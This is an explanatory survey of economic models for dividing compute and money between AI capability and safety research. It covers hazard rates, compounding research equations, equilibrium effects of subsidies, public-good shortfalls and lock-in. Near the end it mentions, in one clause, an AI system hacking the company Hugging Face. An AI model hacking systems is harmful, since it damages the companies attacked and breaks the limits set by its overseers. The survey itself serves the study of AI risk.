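# Economic Models of Safety Investment When Returns Increase and Capability Compounds

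## Safety work, capability work and three ways returns can rise

Economic models of safety investment describe how a society, a company or a set of rivals divides limited resources between capability research, which makes a technology more powerful, and safety research, which makes a technology of given power less likely to cause a catastrophe. The resources may be money, researchers or computing power, and the technology in most of the recent work is artificial intelligence. A researcher or chip used for one kind of research is unavailable for the other, so all the models begin with a split. They differ mainly in how the split affects later periods and in how rivals respond.

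The split between safety and capability work became a practical question in 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on AI companies, including Amodei's own Anthropic, to slow the growth of capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) recounts that leaders of rival companies voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for such pacing. Critics answered that intervention might mostly protect the companies already in front. More detailed proposals followed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) gave an example in which capability work falls from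 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) discussed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories stop at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough to go on.

All these schemes provide time or chips for safety research, so their value depends on how much protection a month of that research yields. Amodei thinks the yield has risen steeply, and that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. That may well be right, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

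Even the present split between safety and capability work is only roughly known. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power that the company used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 percent of the part that AI systems used when they did the research themselves. These figures err on the low side because Anthropic counted work that advanced both aims equally as capability work. Such work has a spillover, which means that one sort of research affects the results of another.

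Capability research, safety research and serving customers all use the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) expresses this constraint as x + s + i = 1, where x, s and i are the shares of a laboratory's computing power ("compute") that go to capability research, safety research and customers, respectively. In the reference case, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a safety share that stays at 5 percent provides twice as much compute after half a year.

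### Hazard and survival

To compare one split with another, a model needs a measure of danger. Many take theirs from environmental economics, where the hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Write it h(t). Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard,

H = ∫ h(t) dt,

and the probability of getting through the period without a catastrophe, the survival probability, is e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−H).

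For small risks, the cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. The two numbers differ more for large risks. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent in a worked example of development at full speed. Gan converts this into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.386, since e^(−1.386) is one quarter, the chance of not losing control.

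Cumulative hazards, unlike probabilities, add across periods. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and two consecutive periods at that level total 2.773, which is a 94 percent chance. Halving the hazard from 1.386 to 0.693 lowers the probability to 50 percent, rather than halving it to 37.5. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals caps the existential risk that each company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at this cap for thirty months would accumulate a hazard of 0.30, which is a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, and a second company at the same cap would add its own hazard to the total.

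The effect of slowing down on H depends on the source of the hazard. State risk accrues for as long as a given level of technology is in use, because a deployed system could do harm in any month. Transition risk (some papers say "step risk") comes from advancing to a new level, and depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. A developer who takes twice as long over the same advance therefore doubles the months of state risk without changing the transition risk, unless the extra months go into safety research that lowers both. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only state risk. The hazard is zero while capability is at or below a safety threshold. Above the threshold, it stays the same or rises as the gap widens, so if a developer pauses after passing the threshold, some danger remains until safety catches up.

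### Static and dynamic models

In a static model, the parties choose once and nothing carries over to a later date. Fudenberg and Koh classify two well-known models of AI races as static because the firms in them make once-and-for-all decisions about speed and safety. In a dynamic model, stocks such as capability and safety knowledge change over time and carry over from one date to the next. Safety knowledge is the set of methods that safety research has built up and that lower risk at later dates. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, which is dynamic, each of two firms can change its speed of development at any moment, anywhere from a pause to a full race, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds.

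A model with a single round is static, however many years that round covers. If the round covers ten years, safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe during it, but the model does not represent whether the money was spent in year one or year nine. In a dynamic model, the same spending may protect several later periods or come too late for the most dangerous ones.

People who speak of rising returns to research often mean increasing returns to scale, accumulation or compounding, without saying which. Increasing returns to scale relate inputs to output at one moment, so a static model can include them. Accumulation and compounding relate the stock at one date to the stock at a later one, so a static model can't include either.

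### Scale, accumulation and compounding

A process has increasing returns to scale when doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that AI models have this property because a developer trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it has chips for. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on running copies. Twice the I means twice the copies and twice the output. More T makes each copy better at turning running compute into output. Epoch AI combines the two into

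output ∝ I · T^c,

with c somewhere around 1, though with much uncertainty. Take c = 1, and let a developer start with 10^26 operations for training and as many for running. If it doubles both, it uses twice the compute and gets four times the output. The property has limits. Developers can trade training against running compute over a few factors of ten at most, and producing a word fragment must take at least one operation or so, which means that output per chip cannot rise for ever.

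Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow in proportion, so they can be increasing even when each input alone has diminishing returns. Suppose output is X^0.6 · Z^0.6. Doubling X alone raises output by 52 percent. Doubling X again raises output by another 52 percent but takes twice as many additional units. Doubling X and Z together multiplies output by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

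Accumulation means that the results of past work persist and add up, without making new work more productive. Suppose a team has 100 tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems and writes 10 more each year. If no test goes out of date, it will have 110 tests after one year, 120 after two and 130 after three. The tests from the first year are still useful in the third, so there is a return on starting early, but the team still adds only 10 tests in the thirtieth year. Safety knowledge accumulates this way in the baseline of several recent models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, it grows by a constant amount per month as long as the share of compute in safety research and the productivity of that research stay constant.

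With compounding, the existing stock makes further additions faster. If the team's old tests help it write new ones, so that the collection grows by 10 percent each year, 100 tests become 110, then 121, then 133. The difference from accumulation is small over three years, but after thirty years the accumulating team has 400 tests and the compounding team has about 1,745.

Steady growth of 10 percent a year, as in a bank deposit, is the familiar kind of compounding. In a weaker kind, the additions get larger every year but grow more slowly than the stock, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the additions grow faster than the stock, compounding is stronger and the percentage rate rises. Which of these holds for AI capability is the main question in the economics of AI research, and the standard tool for studying it is a single equation.

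### The research equation

The equation goes back to a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation used here it reads

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ.

A is the level of the technology, for example how efficiently software turns computing power into useful work. R is research effort, which may be people or machines. The left side of the equation is the speed at which A rises, and θ is a constant that sets the units and the general productivity of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains each exponent as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the speed of progress when one input rises by 1 percent and everything else stays fixed.

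The exponent λ describes how the speed of research depends on the amount of research effort at a given moment. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double it. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth theory for a world in which machines can do almost all work, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take λ to be below 1 in the standard case, because research can't be divided perfectly among many people. Two teams may make the same discovery, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

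The exponent φ on the existing stock of technology, A, measures how past discoveries affect the speed of new ones. If φ is zero, they neither help nor hinder, and with constant effort the technology grows by a constant amount each period. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, as when the easiest discoveries are made first. If φ is positive, old results help produce new ones, which is compounding. The literature's vocabulary tends to obscure the difference between the absolute speed of progress and the percentage growth rate. Trammell and Korinek write the equation for the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, which is proportional to A^(−β) · R^λ, with β = 1 − φ. When economists report that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that β is positive, which is true whenever φ is below 1, even if discoveries compound. At φ = 0.6, doubling A raises the absolute speed of progress by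 52 percent and lowers the percentage growth rate by 24 percent, so research has become easier by the first measure and harder by the second.

If the number of researchers is fixed and φ is below 1, percentage growth declines over time. Economists usually read the historical record this way. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has needed ever more research effort. If effort grows steadily, the technology can too, at a rate equal to the growth rate of effort times λ/(1 − φ). With both exponents at 0.6 and the number of researchers rising by 2 percent a year, A rises by 3 percent a year.

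All of this changes if AI does the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through the case. Let A measure how efficiently AI systems run, and hold the number of chips fixed. When A doubles, each copy needs half the compute, and the same chips support twice as many automated researchers. Research effort is then proportional to the technology, R = kA. Putting this into the research equation gives

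dA/dt = θ · k^λ · A^(φ+λ),

and after division by A, the growth rate is

(dA/dt)/A = θ · k^λ · A^(φ+λ−1).

The growth rate rises with A exactly when φ + λ is greater than 1, so neither exponent has to exceed 1 on its own. If both are 0.6, the sum is 1.2, and each doubling of the technology raises its growth rate by about 15 percent. Returns to research effort still diminish at every date, since doubling the number of automated researchers overnight would speed up progress by only 52 percent. Growth can accelerate anyway because the added researchers raise A a little sooner, and the higher A supplies more researchers, who raise it further.

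The condition also links compounding to scale, because φ + λ is the degree of returns to scale in A and R taken together. Doubling both inputs multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(φ+λ). *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that growth decays toward zero if the process by which capability feeds on itself has decreasing returns, and that capability goes to infinity in finite time if it has increasing returns.

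A numerical example is the easiest way to see how much the sum matters. Suppose four technologies start at A = 1 and initially grow by 10 percent a year, with dA/dt = 0.1 · A^m, where m is the combined exponent φ + λ.

| Combined exponent m | A after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years | Growth rate in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accumulation only) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4% a year |
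| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6% a year |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 10% a year |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | 400 | 40% a year |

After five years the technologies are close together and would be hard to tell apart with noisy data. In the last row A becomes infinite at year 20, which no real technology does. Chan and colleagues treat this as a point where the mathematics stops applying, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware runs only so fast. They expect the condition for acceleration to fail eventually as AI approaches physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues add that exponents can change, so growth may accelerate for some years and then settle.

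The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that R rises in proportion to A. This is natural when A measures the cost of running a model, but when A measures the cost of training one, progress brings better researchers instead of more of them, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption questionable in that case. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a more general rule, which can be written as R = k · A^η. The condition becomes φ + λη > 1. With both exponents at 0.6 and η at 0.5, the sum is 0.9, so growth fades even though machines do all the research. A shortage of chips for experiments, of data, or of people for the tasks that machines cannot do would weaken the loop in the same way. Chan and colleagues' central estimates exceed the threshold for a future in which automation is complete, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the present feedback is still below theirs.

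The usual equation for the growth of safety knowledge leaves out the existing stock of that knowledge. In Gan's version, for example, growth depends on the safety share and the capability of current models. Safety knowledge in that model compounds only if more capable models make safety research more productive, whereas capability compounds on its own.

### What the returns to safety are returns in

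Capability has benchmarks, but safety knowledge has no natural unit. Economists define it by its effect on the hazard rate, which a stock S of safety knowledge multiplies by e^(−S). Adding ln 2 (about 0.693) to S halves the hazard rate, whatever the initial value of S. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard rate at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

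Suppose a technology has a hazard rate of 8 percent a month, and each year of safety research adds 0.693 to S. If capability stands still, the hazard rate halves each year, from 8 percent to 4, 2 and then 1. The returns to a year of work are constant when measured in S or in the proportion of hazard removed, but they fall from 4 to 2 to 1 when measured in percentage points of hazard, even though the research is equally good each year.

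The right measure depends on the purpose. A regulator who sets a fixed ceiling on hazard needs to measure proportional reductions. In the scenario in Gan's paper on ceilings, the most advanced model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard without any safety research, and reaching the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. The first halving removes half of the original hazard and the last removes about one fifty-seventh, but both require the same addition to safety knowledge. Someone who judged the programme by the absolute amount of hazard removed would be tempted to stop well before the hazard fell to the ceiling.

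A third measure, the probability of catastrophe, is the one most people care about, and it behaves differently from the first two. Suppose a period of development has a cumulative hazard of 5.545 without any safety knowledge, and the stock of safety knowledge is in place before the period begins.

| Safety knowledge S | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Fall in probability from the last 0.693 of S |
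|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.545 | 99.6% | |
| 0.693 | 2.773 | 93.8% | 5.9 points |
| 1.386 | 1.386 | 75.0% | 18.8 points |
| 2.079 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 25.0 points |
| 2.773 | 0.347 | 29.3% | 20.7 points |
| 3.466 | 0.173 | 15.9% | 13.4 points |

Returns in this measure first rise and then fall. If H is the remaining cumulative hazard, a small addition to S lowers the probability of catastrophe by H · e^(−H) per unit, which is largest at H = 1, where the probability is 63 percent. Halving the hazard has little effect when catastrophe is almost certain, because it remains very likely, or when catastrophe is already remote, because there is little risk left to remove. Two people can therefore agree about how safety research works but disagree about whether its returns are rising, because one puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent and the other at 20 percent.

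Whether returns diminish also depends on the input. In Gan's baseline, half of what a laboratory learns about safety at the reference share comes from staff studying models already in use, which requires no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth. Returns to compute therefore diminish sharply, but returns to time are constant, because at an unchanged share the twelfth month adds as much to S as the first.

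## Partial and general equilibrium when returns increase

Gan's square-root rule describes how much a laboratory learns from extra compute once it has the compute. A funder starts with money, and what the money buys depends on how other people react to the spending. Suppose a government spends an extra dollar on safety research. Partial equilibrium analysis examines one market or decision and holds everything outside it fixed, including researchers' wages, the price of compute, rivals' plans and the pace of capability progress. The dollar therefore buys a dollar's worth of safety research at today's prices. General equilibrium analysis lets prices, wages and all other actors' choices adjust together until nobody has a reason to change. The dollar may then raise wages, draw people out of capability research, or lead a company to cut its own safety budget.

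A partial equilibrium analysis is far easier to carry out than a general one, and it is accurate enough for a small market that hardly affects its neighbours. Increasing returns make such markets rare, and they also complicate the general analysis. Even without increasing returns, the two analyses can give quite different answers because researchers are scarce.

### Where the extra dollar goes

Suppose that 1,000 people can do research on advanced AI, that each can work on either safety or capability, and that all earn $500,000 a year. A hundred work on safety and 900 on capability. The government then doubles the safety payroll from $50 million to $100 million. If wages stay fixed, this pays for 200 safety researchers. But the extra hundred can only come from capability employers, who will bid to keep them, so the number who move to safety depends on how much those employers cut their hiring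 when wages rise.

| Response of capability employers to a 1% rise in wages | New wage | Safety researchers | Capability researchers | Part of the extra $50 million that goes into higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages held fixed (partial answer) | $500,000 | 200 | 900 | none |
| Cut hiring by 1% | $550,000 | 182 | 818 | 18% |
| Cut hiring by 0.2% | $666,000 | 150 | 850 | 50% |
| No cut at all | $1,000,000 | 100 | 900 | 100% |

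The partial equilibrium answer implies that 1,100 people are employed, 100 more than exist. It overstates the gain in safety research and omits the loss in capability research, which may matter as much to a funder who worries about the balance between the two. In the second row, these errors cancel in the ratio of safety to capability researchers, which is 2 to 9, as in the partial answer. In the last row, the subsidy only raises pay for people who already had jobs.

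In the same way, part of a small subsidy goes into higher pay. That part is σ/(σ + (1 − σ)ε), where σ is safety's share of the pool and ε is the percentage by which capability employers cut hiring when wages rise by 1 percent. With σ at 0.1 and ε at 1, a tenth of the subsidy goes into pay. If nobody else can do safety researchers' work, they form a pool of their own, σ is 1, and the whole subsidy goes into pay until new specialists finish their training. Over a decade, high salaries would attract people from physics or finance, and the result would move back toward the partial-equilibrium one. A fixed pool is therefore a better assumption for a two-year programme than for a twenty-year one.

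Companies may also respond by changing their own safety budgets. The forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* assumes that AI companies pay for some safety work because it protects their brand and keeps lawsuits and regulators away. They fund it until the last dollar spent on safety earns as much as the last dollar spent on capability. An outsider who pays for the same work then mostly replaces money that the company would have spent.

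When a charity pays for a company's safety work, it can mostly free the company's own money for capability. Suppose a company has $100 million, and its best split is $10 million for monitoring its systems and $90 million for capability. A charity then provides $1 million worth of monitoring. The company now has the equivalent of $101 million, and if it keeps the same proportions it wants $10.1 million of monitoring. It pays for $9.1 million itself and moves the $900,000 it saves to capability, so total monitoring rises by only $100,000.

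This conclusion assumes that the company would otherwise have paid for the charity's work. The post accepts that the argument applies much less to work that guards against extreme risks and has little commercial use, and that some companies may fund such work for its own sake. It does not estimate how much safety research falls into each category. A related post, *Notes on risk compensation*, describes a laboratory that responds to better safety methods by choosing a higher level of capability, which can cancel or outweigh the benefit.

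### Falling costs and the trouble with competition

In all these examples, each side pays a going wage and gets ordinary returns. Increasing returns create a deeper problem because the textbook theory of perfect competition can't accommodate them. In that theory, firms are too small to influence the price, and each sells until the price equals its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

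Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and $1 to serve each unit of output. The average cost is $11 a unit at 100 million units and $2 at a billion, while the marginal cost is always $1. If several developers offer the same thing, each gains by undercutting the others as long as the price is above $1, so the price falls to $1. Revenue then covers only the cost of serving customers, and every developer loses its $1 billion, however much it sells. A developer that foresees this will not train the model. In practice, the survivors charge more than marginal cost, so they have some power over the price, and the largest has the lowest average cost. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist W. Brian Arthur, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start".

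Epoch AI sets aside price effects when it derives its claim that doubling compute can quadruple output. If customers spend a fixed total on AI services, four times the output sells at a quarter of the price and brings in no more revenue. The technology still has increasing returns, but a developer's reason to expand depends on how much customers will buy as the price drops.

Marshall reconciled competition with increasing returns by placing the economies of scale outside the firm. Suppose that a hundred small workshops make cutlery in one town. A workshop can't lower its unit costs by expanding on its own, but costs fall for all of them as the trade grows, because the town acquires skilled workers and specialist suppliers. Each owner takes the size of the trade as given and competes in the usual way. Economists call these economies external to the firm and internal to the industry.

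In 1926 the Italian economist Piero Sraffa objected that economies of this kind hardly exist. Economies that come from a firm's own growth are incompatible with perfect competition. Those that come from general progress, such as better transport, lower costs in many industries at once, so nobody can study one industry while holding the others fixed. Only economies shared within a single industry and confined to it avoid both problems, and Sraffa thought these the rarest of all. He argued similarly that an industry that uses much of a scarce input raises costs for the other industries that need it, while an industry that uses little can get a bit more at almost no extra cost. The AI researchers in the table are an example of a heavily used scarce input, since doubling the safety payroll raises the wage bill of everyone who hires from the same pool.

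Sraffa proposed treating costs as constant as a first approximation and then turning to the theory of monopoly. He reasoned that most manufacturers could produce more at lower cost but stop because they cannot sell more at the same price. Two years later, Allyn Young's *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) argued instead that the mistake was to analyse a single firm or industry at all. In Young's example, the early printer's successors include today's printers and the makers of wood pulp, paper, ink, type metal and printing machinery, and each of these trades could exist only once there was enough demand for printed matter to keep it busy. A larger market supports finer specialisation, which makes goods cheaper and so enlarges the market again. Change therefore "propagates itself in a cumulative way", and supply and demand curves for a single product leave out most of it.

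Safety work may well have returns of this sort. One laboratory with a few safety staff will write its own tests for dangerous behaviour. Fifty such laboratories could support firms that specialise in these tests, along with suppliers of tools for those firms. If so, early spending buys expensive work but also makes later work cheaper. Young also warned that such gains come slowly. Even an all-powerful planner could not fit half a century's progress into a few years, because people have to learn new trades and capital takes time to build up.

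### Romer's equilibrium with too little research

Young had made his argument in words, and economists lacked the mathematics to turn it into a model of growth. Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, supplied such a model by treating knowledge as the source of external economies. Romer points out that specialised suppliers sell ordinary goods at a price, so their benefits are not strictly spillovers. Knowledge does spill over, because a firm can neither patent all of it nor keep it secret.

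In Romer's model a firm's output depends on its own knowledge k, on the total knowledge K of all firms, and on inputs such as labour that are in fixed supply. One of the examples uses the form

output = k^ν · K^γ,

where ν is at most 1 and ν + γ is greater than 1. Take ν = 0.8 and γ = 0.4. A firm that doubles its own knowledge while K stays put gets 74 percent more output, so its private returns diminish. If all firms double their knowledge, K doubles too, and each gets 130 percent more. Returns diminish for every firm separately and increase for all of them together. The diminishing private returns let a competitive equilibrium exist, since no firm can grow without limit at the others' expense. Romer also assumes that research has diminishing returns at any one time, which caps the growth rate of knowledge and stops the model from running off to infinity.

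Firms do too little research in equilibrium because each counts the gain from its own k and ignores the small rise in K that helps everyone else. With these exponents, the private return to knowledge is ν/(ν + γ), or two thirds, of the social return, and a subsidy that pays one third of every firm's research costs would close the gap. The firms could in principle agree to do more research, but each would be tempted to shirk, and even if they all merged, newcomers could enter and use the knowledge for free.

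Romer's evidence that growth works this way was suggestive. Productivity growth in the world's leading economy had risen from about zero in the eighteenth-century Netherlands to 2.3 percent a year in the United States after 1890. Increasing returns to knowledge could explain this rise, but so could a steadily growing number of researchers. The argument about underinvestment doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it requires only the spillover.

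### Safety knowledge as a public good

Much safety knowledge is nonrival, meaning that one developer's use of it doesn't leave less for others. A method for detecting deception in one company's model may also work in other companies' models without having to be rediscovered.

Suppose that five equal developers would each gain the same benefit from a method, and that whoever pays for it cannot charge the rest. The payer bears the whole cost but receives one fifth of the benefit. It will stop spending when the last dollar brings it one dollar and the group five. The size of the resulting shortfall in research depends on how fast returns diminish. If the benefit grows with the square root of total spending, the five together spend 4 percent of the amount that would be best for them as a group. For n developers and a benefit that grows with spending to the power a, where a is below 1, the fraction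 is n^(−1/(1−a)). With five developers, it is about 12 percent when a is 0.25 and less than 0.2 percent when a is 0.75. The shortfall is therefore largest when returns diminish slowly, which is also when additional research would have been most productive.

One fifth also overstates the share of the benefit that a developer captures, because most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt are not AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists spillovers and large upfront costs among the reasons the industry provides too little safety research. Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, to cover them against catastrophic losses. Such an insurer would pay the claims of all five companies in the example, so it would save money on every company that a new safety method protected, and it could justify research that none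 of them would fund alone. However, insured firms have less reason to be careful, and Trout expects no such insurer to appear unless governments require the cover.

Selling the method would be another way to recover its cost. But any price above the cost of copying will keep some developers from using it, which is bad when an accident at one company can hurt everybody. Public funding with free publication avoids this problem, though part of the money may still go into higher wages.

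Capability research spills over as well, since companies learn from one another's products and hire one another's staff. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model in which AI investment, automation and economic output all adjust to one another, has an optional setting for these spillovers. When it is on, investors overlook some of the wider benefits of research and invest too little in AI development. The fact that knowledge is nonrival therefore does not by itself show that the market favors capability over safety. The market does so only if developers capture a larger share of the benefit from capability than from safety. They probably do, because customers pay for a more capable product while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to strangers. *GATE* cannot show how competing companies would behave, because it avoids assumptions about the structure of the AI market by calculating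 the choices of a single benevolent planner.

### More than one resting place

In Romer's model, firms invest too little in equilibrium, and a subsidy raises investment. Increasing returns can also produce several equilibria, each of which persists once reached. If researchers prefer a field with many colleagues, good tools and plenty of jobs, both a large safety field and a tiny one can sustain themselves. An extra dollar then usually has a small, temporary effect, but near a tipping point its effect may be large and permanent.

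*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies how a market ends up at one equilibrium instead of another. Two technologies, A and B, improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one by one in random order, and half naturally prefer A while half prefer B. In a simple version from Puffert's *Path Dependence*, people who prefer A get 10 from A and 8 from B when there are no earlier adopters, and those who prefer B get the reverse. Every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's payoff. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who naturally prefer B get more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

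Before that point the lead goes up and down by chance. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers, and the first barrier it reaches decides the market permanently. With these payoffs, a technology that is ten adoptions ahead has about a 75 percent chance of winning. The result is path dependent because it depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the technologies.

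The technology that wins may be the worse of the two. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and everyone after that chooses A too. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if people had adopted B instead. In the same way, a method of building AI that is easier to control could lose to a riskier one that performs better at the start.

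Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people with foresight would avoid such a trap, since the owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the loss later. Puffert replies that in the cases where path dependence matters, people seldom know the later payoffs in advance. The objection is weaker still for a safety method that nobody owns, because no owner stands to recover the early loss. According to Arthur, rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse, so foresight may not help. He also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

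### Redirecting research for good

The most complete study of how a subsidy might undo such a lead concerns pollution. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, divide the economy into a clean and a dirty sector, for example renewable energy and fossil fuels. A fixed number of scientists choose which sector to work on, and research builds on what its own sector has already achieved. In simplified notation,

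A(t) = (1 + g · s) · A(t − 1),

where A is a sector's productivity, s is the share of scientists working on it and g is its growth rate when all of them do. With a constant share of scientists, each sector therefore compounds at a steady rate.

Scientists go where the profits are. For clean research relative to dirty research, profit depends on

(p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) · (L_c/L_d) · (A_c/A_d),

where p is the price of the sector's output, L is the number of workers it employs and α measures the importance of machines in production. The price term favours the backward sector, whose output is scarce. The employment term favours the larger sector, which buys more machines. The productivity term favours the advanced sector, because a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10 percent improvement to a poor one. The balance of these forces depends on how easily one output replaces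 the other. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which in their model is the percentage by which the ratio of quantities used changes when relative prices change by 1 percent. Apart from a small correction for progress in the current year, relative profit is proportional to (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)), so whenever ε is above 1, a lead attracts more research and grows.

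If α = 1/3 and ε = 4, the exponent is 2. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns about a quarter of the profit, and all the scientists work on dirty technology. Without intervention, the gap widens every year, and in the model this always ends in environmental disaster. A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. If g is 10 percent in both sectors, the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues imply that a subsidy equal to 340 percent of clean research profits is enough to move every scientist to clean research at the start. The required rate falls as clean technology catches up. After eight years the subsidy can end, because clean research is then more profitable and scientists continue it without the subsidy.

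A five-year delay makes the policy more expensive because dirty technology pulls further ahead. The opening subsidy then has to be about 1,040 percent, and the programme lasts thirteen years. The size of the subsidy needed also partly reconciles the optimistic result with Arthur's pessimism about subsidies. A temporary subsidy works if it is large enough to carry the trailing technology past the leader, but ordinary subsidies are usually much smaller.

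A temporary policy can have a permanent effect only because research responds to past success. If scientists chose between the two sectors at random, no temporary measure could prevent the disaster. The outcome depends just as much on how easily clean output replaces dirty output. When the two are weak substitutes, dirty production keeps growing even after all research has moved to the clean sector, and the government has to intervene permanently. When they are complements, with ε below 1, research flows to the backward sector without any help. A temporary subsidy then has no long-run effect, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

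Treating safety research as "clean" and capability research as "dirty" is an illustration, not a result from Acemoglu and colleagues, and the analogy fails in several ways. It would imply that capability attracts talent because it is ahead, that a few years of generous safety funding would shift the advantage to safety, and that each year of delay would increase the funding needed.

The biggest difficulty is that safety research does not replace capability research. A solar panel does the job of a coal plant, but nobody buys a safety method instead of an AI system. Customers want a system that is both capable and safe, so the two look more like complements, but the complements case doesn't fit either. Its gloomy conclusion depends on the assumption that each unit of dirty output always does the same damage, whereas safety research is meant to reduce the damage that a given amount of capability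 does. In the environmental model, it would be closer to a filter on the chimney than to a solar panel. A better counterpart to the clean sector is AI designs that are easier to control and could replace riskier ones. The argument about early leads and temporary subsidies applies fairly well to these designs.

Safety research may also lack the compounding that makes an early lead grow. If safety knowledge accumulates without compounding, as in Gan's equation, a temporary increase in funding leaves a larger stock of knowledge but doesn't speed up its later growth. The larger stock is a lasting benefit, but it differs from a permanent change in what researchers work on.

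Once clean energy is good enough, revenue from customers keeps its scientists in the field after the subsidy ends. Safety knowledge that anyone can use for free earns its discoverer little, however advanced it becomes. Companies will pay for the part of safety work that keeps their products reliable and helps them avoid lawsuits, and *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* reports that this part grew after an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face. Without the subsidy, researchers who work on dangers that customers don't notice would have to find other jobs, many of them in capability research, unless liability, insurance or regulation had given someone a reason to keep paying them.

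## One-period models of how much to spend on safety

The question of how much safety research a society should want comes before the question of who pays for it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, approaches it the way economists approach spending on safer roads, by putting a price on the lives at stake and comparing it with the cost of protecting them. The model is static, with one decision and one moment of danger, and is simple enough to work through on paper.

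US government agencies value an average American life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so if AI carried a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to eliminate it. If the danger falls within the next two decades, they could each pay $5,000 a year over that period, which is a little under 6 percent of GDP per person. Jones rounds this to 5 percent. The calculation places no value on future generations.

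The $100,000 is a ceiling because it is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that removed half the risk would be worth half as much. As a benchmark, Jones also offers the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows whether that was the right amount, and Jones does not claim it was.

### A single moment of danger

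In the formal model, a society has income y for a period of perhaps ten years and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The society chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, with c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the well-being that people get from consumption during the period, V is the value of the life they have left after it, and β discounts that later life to the present. Income is given from outside, unlike in Jones's growth model of 2016, where societies buy more safety as they grow richer. At the best level of spending,

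u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

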